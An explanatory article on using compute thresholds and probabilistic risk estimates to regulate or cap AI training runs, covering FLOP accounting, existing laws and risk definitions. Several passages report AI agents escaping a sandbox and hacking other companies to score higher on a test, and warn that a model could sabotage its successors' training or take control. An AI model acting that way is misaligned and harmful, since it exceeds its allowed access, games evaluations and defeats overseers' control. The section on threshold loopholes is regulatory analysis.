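# Using Risk Estimates for AI Training Runs to Set Limits on Scaling

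## Training compute and why governments watch it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Governments began using it in 2023 to identify models that need closer oversight. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and officials can learn the size of a large training run before anyone has used the model. Using chips and compute as a point of control is called compute governance.

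Existing laws impose duties such as testing and reporting on developers that carry out very large training runs. During 2026, the more demanding idea of limiting how fast the most capable models improve gained support among AI companies and researchers. Whoever sets such a limit has to justify its level. They could do so by estimating how likely a training run is to lead to a catastrophe and deciding how much of that risk people should accept.

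### What a training run is

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. During training, computers feed data through the model and adjust the parameters to improve its output. A training run is the whole computation that produces a model. For language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the run has two main parts.

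In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and the computer adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. After trillions of predictions, the model can continue almost any text and has acquired a good deal of factual knowledge.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or writing software, and a grading procedure scores the attempts. The computer then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers may also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective dataset.

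Inference is using a model to produce output without changing its parameters. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but the requests of many millions of users add up. Answering users does not count towards training compute. However, training by reinforcement learning also involves a lot of inference, because the model has to produce attempts before they can be graded.

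Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each FLOP is an arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with fractional parts. A FLOP count gives the total number of operations, while FLOP per second is a measure of a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled.

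Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give an example with the A100, an AI chip made by Nvidia and rated at 312 trillion operations per second. In a week of continuous work at that speed, one chip performs

312 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

The laws discussed below use figures of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 25 or 26 zeros). At the A100's rated speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 4,100 chips three months, and a run of 10^26 would take about 41,000. Real runs need more chips than their rated speed implies, because chips fall well short of it, but using newer chips reduces the number because they are several times faster.

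### Why compute can serve as a point of control

Compute is easier for a government to monitor than data or algorithms. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings with enough power to run them, and an inspector can count the chips. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy in seconds and send across a border.

The supply of AI chips is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI training chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the newest production lines depend on. A rule that binds a few chip firms and the large cloud companies therefore covers much of the world's capacity for large training runs.

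Training compute can also be estimated earlier than other measures. A developer has to reserve chips and plan the run months ahead. For this reason, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of official questions and answers, assumes that a company can know before training ends whether its model will cross a legal threshold. The number of users is unknown until release, and a model's capabilities can't be tested before the model exists.

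Heim and Koessler also describe some practical advantages of measuring training compute. The number of operations is easy to calculate, and outside parties such as cloud providers can check it without seeing a company's secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold applies to rich companies but not to universities and small firms. Evasion is also partly self-defeating, since a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model.

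They conclude that compute should serve as an initial filter to find models that need closer examination, and that this examination should then decide what safeguards a model needs. They call compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities" and consider it an even cruder proxy for risk. Some high-compute models are harmless, some low-compute models are dangerous, and better methods gradually reduce the compute needed for a given ability. They accept that risk estimates and capability tests track danger more closely, but they object to using these as the first filter because nobody can yet measure risk or capabilities easily and early enough.

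Critics object that compute is a weak proxy for risk. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, asked whether regulation should depend on cost and computation at all, or on an evaluation of a system's actual risks. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published by Transformer, replies that someone has to decide which models to evaluate, and that fully testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would be ruinous for start-ups and mostly wasted. With a compute threshold as a filter, regulators can test the few largest models and restrict only those that fail.

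That reply is persuasive, but it depends on the second stage being in place. If the tests are poor, or if nobody has agreed what counts as failing, the filter produces little more than a list of large models.

### A threshold is different from a cap

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties begin, while a compute cap is the most compute a training run may use. The two are easy to confuse because both are expressed as a number of FLOP.

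A company planning a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have to notify a regulator, test the model and document the results under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it could then carry on. A cap at the same level would prohibit the run.

A mistake in setting a threshold has very different consequences from a mistake in setting a cap. If a threshold is too low, some companies run unnecessary tests. If a cap is too low, the public loses whatever a harmless model would have provided, and if it is too high, a dangerous run goes ahead with apparent official approval. Companies also have more reason to cheat under a cap. Transformer dismisses the worry that companies will hide large runs, arguing that a firm spending hundreds of millions on one is unlikely to lie to the government about it. This is plausible when reporting a run honestly only means some paperwork, but less plausible when it would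 prevent the company from training the model.

Heim and Koessler would let a regulator attach precautionary safeguards to a compute threshold, provided that it can remove them if they prove unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues similarly treat a threshold as a filter and a trigger for scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it. The published arguments for thresholds therefore mostly support scrutiny, and an advocate of caps needs further arguments.

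### The thresholds in law

The United States set the first working threshold on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, describe how they protected the models from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

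The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, with a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm. According to the European Commission, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The company may argue that its model is an exception, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties for models with systemic risk no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

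These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

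In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower transparency law that kept the 10^26 threshold and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which also uses the 10^26 threshold.

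| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | No longer in force since 20 January 2025 | Notify the government, report on security, share red-teaming results |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force, with fines available since 2 August 2026 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
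| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours |

None of the four forbids a training run because of its size.

Definitions of training compute differ in which operations they include. The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory passages at its start, include everything that raises a model's capabilities before release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. California's law also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In 2024, Heim and Koessler preferred to count pretraining alone, partly because fine-tuning typically added only about 1 percent. Developers have since moved much more compute into reinforcement learning, which weakens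 that argument.

### Where the numbers came from

According to the European Commission, the 10^25 threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far, and the Commission may change the figure so that it keeps doing so. At the time, a training run of that size cost an estimated tens of millions of euros. The threshold separates the leading models from the rest, whether or not the leading models are dangerous.

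No publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order, which used that number as a stopgap until the Secretary of Commerce defined something better. According to Transformer, thresholds like this one are meant to find "anticipated" risks, meaning abilities that current models lack and the next ones may have, such as giving real help with building a biological weapon. A regulator could set the threshold above GPT-4 and below the expected size of GPT-5, test any model that crosses it, and raise it if the tests find nothing. California and New York later used the 10^26 figure too.

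Neither threshold is based on an estimated probability of harm. The Commission's explanation of its 10^25 FLOP threshold contains no such estimate, and neither does the text of the American measures, which use 10^26. It is doubtful that anyone could have calculated one in 2023. Heim and Koessler describe the uncertainty about risk at different levels of compute as high, so they expect any threshold to catch too many models or too few.

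It is also unclear whether a threshold should be raised or lowered. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a dangerous model then needs less compute. Evidence that models of a given size are harmless is a reason to raise it, as is the growing number of small companies that can afford a run of that size. Stronger social defences are another reason to raise it, since a country that copes well with cyberattacks can tolerate more capable models.

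Europe has already run into this problem. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, and at that pace it increases tenfold in about 20 months. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold, which dates from 2023. Experts and national governments had urged an update. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but as of April the Commission had not committed to changing it.

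### From reporting to limits in 2026

Until the summer of 2026 the argument was mostly about which models companies should report and test, but an accident at OpenAI changed its tone. On 21 July the company revealed that its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They had broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, and later that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

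A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories ask the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" once AI systems do much of the work of developing AI.

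The signatories ask for preparation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), stresses that people could sign it without believing that the time to slow down had come, and thinks this is why so many did. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mowshowitz quotes a count showing that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The letter is good evidence that senior people at competing companies want the option of slowing down, but the signatories gave no figure for the size of the danger, so it is poor evidence about that.

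Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained about this. In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, Soares says experts are divided between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20 percent and those who put it above 90 percent, and that a bridge with such assessments would be closed at once. Mowshowitz replies that fewer people would have signed if the wording had been blunter.

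The first detailed answers came within days. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as control over when AIs above a given capability level come into existence in a given jurisdiction. They propose, among other options, requiring companies to incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month. Unlike any existing threshold, this limit would be written directly as a probability. They concede that it would take more preparation than their other options and leave more to subjective judgement.

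In September, Amodei went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models now. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The other was the OpenAI incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents with no worse aims but greater capabilities could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

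His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
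- The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei says pacing does not mean halting model training. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it making AI systems reliably follow human intentions. His outline of the steps does not quantify the permitted rate of progress, in FLOP or any other unit.

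Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, and points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This matters for any limit based on risk estimates, because a company that estimates the danger of its own product has an interest in the result. Constantin (2026) raised a different objection in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, that Europe had already enacted much of what Amodei was asking for.

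### From the size of a run to a decision

A threshold takes a short route from measurement to policy. The regulator looks at the number of FLOP, and if it is high enough, duties follow. A limit that rests on risk has to take a longer route:

1. State the risk. Somebody must say which outcome counts as a catastrophe, over what period, and whether the estimate concerns one run or all the runs in the world.
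2. Measure the run, or estimate its size in advance from the plan.
3. Predict what the resulting model will be able to do. The same number of FLOP buys more capability each year as methods improve.
4. Estimate the chance that a model with those abilities causes the catastrophe. This depends on much besides size. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because careful training and good safeguards change the odds.
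5. Choose a risk tolerance, the highest probability of the catastrophe that the decision-maker will accept. No measurement can supply this figure.
6. Compare the estimate with the tolerance, and continue, slow down or stop.

A single company could go through these steps for its own run. To turn the result into public policy, a government must also choose something it can limit in practice, such as training compute or the use of AI in AI research, and find a way to check that companies comply. It then needs enough other companies and countries to agree, or the run it stopped could take place elsewhere.

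## Stating the risk question precisely

Suppose a company's safety team reports that a planned training run carries "a 10 percent risk of catastrophe". The chief executive can't do much with that number yet, because it could mean a 10 percent chance that the model helps somebody kill 51 people within five years, or a 10 percent chance that humans permanently lose control of it before training ends. To make the meaning clear, the team has to specify the event, the activity that would cause it, the period, and what would happen if the company cancelled the run.

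### The event

California's SB 53 sets a fairly low bar for a catastrophe. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. All of this harm must come from a single incident, so a wave of small frauds adding up to $1 billion would probably not count. The model must also have done one of the following:

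- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to show how the company complies with such laws, uses the same figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. However, when OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said that its older *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Preparedness Framework* is about "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI could therefore truthfully give two quite different probabilities for the same run, depending on which threshold it used.

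Anthropic has changed its definition of catastrophe. Its original 2023 policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. *Responsible Scaling*, a review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), counts only deaths, with a threshold of 1,000, when comparing that policy with risk limits in other industries. Anthropic's current policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". This definition covers the right sort of event but gives no numerical threshold, so two honest assessors could disagree about whether a given disaster qualified.

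Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) set a much higher bar in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts over several anonymous rounds. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. They concede that outcomes at these three thresholds may not be equally bad, and that small changes to the definitions could shift their results. The thresholds for deaths and financial losses are hard to reconcile, because their ratio is $100,000 per death, compared with $20 million per death or serious injury in SB 53. An expert who expects expensive accidents could therefore give a high probability of "catastrophe" without expecting many people to die.

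*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of limits on AI development, uses a different kind of event, an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The word "irreversible" matters because OpenAI defines loss of control more broadly, as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The escape of OpenAI's own agents in July 2026 arguably fits that definition, although people remained in charge afterwards.

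It is also difficult to say when control has been permanently lost. Lifland and colleagues say that an AI takeover would probably happen in many steps. An early marker would be a chief executive losing the ability to turn off the company's own data centre, and a late marker would be the deaths of more than a billion people. They prefer early markers because governments may lose the power to intervene long before a late one, but they admit that early markers are vague and harder to agree on.

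The table applies the definitions to a cyberattack that AI agents carry out by themselves, causing $300 billion in damage but no deaths or injuries. Amodei described damage on about this scale when he warned about hijacked computers.

| Definition | Human harm | Financial harm | Does the cyberattack count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Yes |
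| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes |
| IAPS | At least 1,000 deaths | None given | No |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Yes |
| Gan | None given | None given | Only if humans can't regain control |

An assessor can avoid much of this trouble by giving a separate probability for each level of harm. Lifland and colleagues recommend a similar approach for regulation, with limits for several levels of harm, from catastrophe up to extinction.

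### The activity

A model can cause harm during training, while its developer uses it internally, or after release. Each stage requires different precautions and has a different deadline for taking them.

davidad (2023), in *Compute Thresholds*, a short proposal that the researcher David Dalrymple published under an online name, concentrates on training. Dalrymple calls an accident at this stage a "lab leak", by analogy with a germ that escapes from a laboratory. If a model can become dangerous partway through a run, a test at the end comes too late. The proposal would therefore have independent inspectors test the largest runs at various points and pause them if necessary. For smaller runs, Dalrymple thinks testing can safely wait until training has finished, provided that the model's output has not yet reached people or vulnerable computer systems. Misuse of these smaller models is still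 a danger, but evaluators have time to look for it.

A leak is hard to picture in pretraining, when the model only predicts text, but easier in reinforcement learning, when developers may give the model software to run and let it act over many steps. The July escape began in one of OpenAI's own test environments and required no action by a customer.

Internal use creates another danger, because AI companies now rely on their models to help build the next ones. Anthropic warns that a model with this kind of access could manipulate how its successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge their safety. A resulting catastrophe might come years later and involve a different model. Forecasters have to specify whether their risk estimate for the earlier model includes such a catastrophe.

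SB 53 covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model but defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. Internal use falls outside that definition, and a separate provision requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An assessor who estimated only the "risk of deployment" in the legal sense would miss both the lab leak and the sabotaged successor.

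When a company is deciding whether to start a run, its risk estimate should cover everything the run is likely to lead to, much of which depends on later decisions. A company that will really withhold a model if it fails its safety tests can claim a lower risk than one that will release it anyway. The safety team should say whether it has assumed that a failing model will be withheld, because an estimate based on that assumption is no longer valid if the chief executive later overrules the tests.

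### The period

A risk of 10 percent over five years is about 2 percent a year, but a risk of 10 percent a year comes to 41 percent over five years. Researchers convert between periods using the hazard, which is the rate at which the catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet.

Write λ(t) for the hazard at time t. Adding it up over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and from that the probability P of a catastrophe:

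H = ∫ λ(t) dt

P = 1 − e^(−H)

The second formula comes from dividing the period into very short intervals of length dt. The chance of getting through one interval safely is 1 − λ(t)dt. The product of these chances is the chance of getting through the whole period safely, and it approaches e^(−H) as the intervals shrink. In an example from Gan, the hazard stays at 0.01 a month for 12 months, so H is 0.12 and P is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

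Hazards are convenient because, unlike probabilities, they can be added together. They can also be greater than 1. In Gan's scenario of unrestricted development, the hazard reaches 1.20 a month at the end, and a full month at that rate would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

Lifland and colleagues provide a useful case, because their proposed limit of 1 percent per company per month sounds small. They assume three leading companies and a dangerous period of 18 months, which makes 54 company-months. If the companies' risks are independent, meaning that an accident at one has no bearing on the chance of an accident at another, the total is

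1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 0.42,

or about 42 percent. This is close to the 40 percent from which they derived the monthly figure.

Independence between companies is a doubtful assumption, since they use similar methods and could make the same mistake. If whatever caused a catastrophe at one company caused one at all of them in the same month, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99^18, or about 17 percent. If no two companies could fail in the same month, the total would be 1 − 0.97^18, or just over 42 percent, which is the highest possible answer and almost the same as the one given by assuming independence.

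The length of the period matters more. If slower development stretched it to 30 months and every company took as much risk as the limit allowed, the same monthly limit of 1 percent would allow a total risk of about 60 percent. A monthly limit caps the total risk only if the period has a defined end. Gan ends it when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This assumes that the danger ends then, perhaps because such a system, if humans still control it, can help make its successors safe.

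A monthly average also doesn't show how the risk changes over time. In Gan's scenario of unrestricted development, which also lasts 18 months, three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months.

Slowing down can raise or lower the total, depending on where the hazard comes from. State hazard comes from the models that people are already using. It depends on how capable those models are, and it builds up for as long as they stay in use. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on the size of the advance, whatever its speed. Gan, who credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, combines the two in one equation:

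λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the most advanced model and dF/dt is its rate of improvement. The state hazard per month is h(F), and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. S is the protection that safety research has built up, and every increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an advance takes 12 months, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a total step hazard of 0.12. The cumulative hazard is 0.24, which gives a probability of 21 percent. If the company takes two years over the same advance and learns nothing about safety, the total state hazard doubles, the step hazard stays the same, and the probability rises to 30 percent. If safety research halves both hazards throughout those two years, the probability falls to 16 percent. Gan assumes that state and step hazard are equal at full speed, but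 nobody has measured either.

A single training run involves both a step risk and a state risk. The company takes the step risk once, when it trains the model. The state risk comes from using the model and continues until the company retires it, so a risk estimate for the run also needs an end date.

### The alternative

The absolute risk of a run is the probability of catastrophe if it goes ahead. The added risk, which companies often call the marginal risk, is the absolute risk minus the probability of catastrophe if the run does not go ahead. The absolute risk is much higher than the added risk when somebody else would train a similar model anyway.

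Imagine that company A is planning a run, and that its closest rival will train a similar model if A does not. The event is an AI incident with more than 1,000 deaths in the next two years, and the probabilities are invented:

| What happens | Probability of the event |
|---|---|
| Company A trains the model | 10 percent |
| Company A cancels, and its rival trains a similar model | 9 percent |
| Nobody trains such a model | 1 percent |

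Company A controls only its own run, so it calculates an added risk of 1 percentage point. A regulator with power over the two companies could stop both from training the model, so it calculates 9 points. Both figures are correct, because the company and the regulator have different choices and so subtract the risk of different alternatives from the same absolute risk.

If the rival were careless enough to raise the second figure to 12 percent, company A's run would reduce the risk. Anthropic uses this kind of reasoning in its current policy, which argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. OpenAI made a similar allowance in 2025, when it said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025).

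But every company can make this argument at once. Several developers could each truthfully report adding 1 point of risk while the industry as a whole imposed 9. AIGI (2025), a report from the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford, makes the regulator's case that discussion tends to focus on individual companies, while society accepts the risk from all of them together.

A company also has an interest in finding that its own contribution is small. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, see this as a weakness of Anthropic's earlier policy. That policy promised a pause but let the company relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones, which they think would have tempted Anthropic to play down the added risk. The current policy drops the promise to pause but requires the company to report absolute risk as well. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on an argument about added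 risk, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

"Somebody else would do it anyway" is a prediction, and the run can affect whether it comes true. Lifland and colleagues estimate that American companies lead Chinese ones by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the Americans halted, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. Cancelling a run may therefore delay the rival's model too, and an estimate of the risk without the run has to account for that delay.

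Some policies express added risk as a ratio, such as a doubling of the chance of a biological attack. IAPS recommends stating the increase in absolute terms instead. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance adds almost nothing, while doubling a one-in-ten chance adds 10 percentage points.

A risk question should also state which safeguards it assumes. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about the same events over the same five years under two scenarios. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk a probability above 10 percent if current practices continued, but only five if people took practical precautions.

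A usable estimate can put all of this into one sentence:

> If [developer] carries out [training run] and uses or releases the model in [stated ways] with [stated safeguards], the probability of [event] by [date] is [P] percent, compared with [Q] percent if [alternative].

For the invented case above, the estimate might read: "If company A trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, uses it in its own research and releases it with its current safeguards, the probability of an AI incident with more than 1,000 deaths by the end of 2028 is 10 percent. If company A cancels the run and its rival trains a similar model, the probability is 9 percent. If nobody trains such a model, it is 1 percent."

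## Measuring the size of a training run

A developer can calculate the number of operations in a training run from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, or from how many chips ran, how fast and for how long. The developer has all of these figures and can check one result against the other, but outsiders often have to guess the figures.

### Counting from the design

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or parts of words. For each token, pretraining takes about six operations per parameter. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into the prediction, and the other four go into working out how to adjust the parameter. This gives the formula

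training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

The active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. In many large models, each token passes through only a fraction of the network. Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is six times the European threshold and three fifths of the American one. If the model used an eighth of its parameters for each token, it would have 4 trillion in total, and an outsider who put that total into the formula would get 4.8 × 10^26, which is eight times too high. The formula also leaves out some operations, such as those that relate each token to earlier ones, which become significant when the texts are very long.

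### Counting from the chips

The other formula is

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training operations. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Suppose the company used 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, at 40 percent utilisation. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they would perform

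20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The two results differ by about 15 percent, which is close enough for most purposes. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates, but only that utilisation was between 30 and 50 percent, would get an estimate between 5.2 × 10^25 and 8.6 × 10^25.

The format of the numbers can make a bigger difference. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit numbers. At the same utilisation, 8-bit training would bring the example to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the American threshold. A law that simply counts operations treats the two formats alike, although an 8-bit operation is less precise.

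Estimates based on cost are even less precise. According to a note published by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model. A budget of $40 million, for example, would buy about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at $4 per chip-hour with 30 percent utilisation and 16-bit numbers, but 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour with 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit numbers.

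### What belongs in the count

When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the size of AI models. But Epoch AI found that compute for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and expected that it could soon exceed pretraining compute.

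Compute for reinforcement learning has to be calculated separately. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, because the model only makes predictions, and training on the attempt takes the usual six. If the model in the example generated 5 trillion tokens of attempts and trained on all of them, generation would add 5 × 10^24 FLOP and training 1.5 × 10^25, for a total of 8 × 10^25 including the original run. If it trained on only the best tenth, generation would take the same compute, but training would take only 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. An inspector therefore needs to know how many tokens the model generated as well as how many it trained on. Chips also tend to run at lower utilisation when they generate text, so applying the 40 percent figure to the whole period would give too high a count.

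Grading the attempts may also take a lot of compute. Developers often train a separate reward model to do it, and Epoch AI says that existing rules don't account for this work.

Synthetic data is training material written by another model. Epoch AI estimates that generating it for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, took about 25 percent of the pretraining budget. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but Biden's executive order did not. Developers also use models to filter and rewrite existing data and to build practice environments with tasks and grading rules, which makes it harder to say where one model's training begins.

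In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". A full count would include training the teacher, running it to produce the outputs, and training the student. Epoch AI says that policies typically count only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. But if policies counted the teacher in full for every student, a company that distilled ten small models from one large one would appear to have trained the large one ten times.

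Whether to count discarded runs depends on what is being estimated. A company may train three versions of a model and release the best, or abandon a run halfway through. These discarded runs contribute little to the released model, so leaving them out gives a better idea of its capabilities. But they matter for the risk of an accident during training, because a model can escape before the company discards it.

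Even the largest run uses only a small part of a leading company's compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per chip-hour and the speed and utilisation used above, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so that quarter's spending would pay for about 70 such runs. For this reason, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes data on how the whole company divides its compute, and Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest which uses a limit should cover.

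### Ways under a threshold

A developer who wants to avoid a threshold can exploit these uncertainties without hiding any chips. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined four techniques that reduce training compute while keeping or improving a model's capabilities. They compared these techniques with the AI Act and with Biden's executive order, which was then still in force.

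| Technique | How it could avoid a threshold | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train a model to just below the threshold, then add a large amount of further training | Include fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute |
| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | Train a student from a teacher that is itself below the threshold | Allow for a saving of up to about 10 times |
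| Expanding a model | Add parameters to a trained model and continue, instead of starting again | Allow for a saving of 20–76 percent |
| Extra inference | Train a smaller model and let it compute for longer on each answer | Take inference into account, at exchange rates that depend on the task |

The fine-tuning gap is the easiest to close. If a company trained the model in the example with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and then fine-tuned it with another 5 × 10^25, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, although neither stage reaches 10^26. It was unclear whether the executive order required the company to add the two together, but California's law now requires it. The 15 percent figure comes from evidence that fine-tuning raises a language model's general performance by about 2 percent once the fine-tuning uses 14.4 percent of the original compute.

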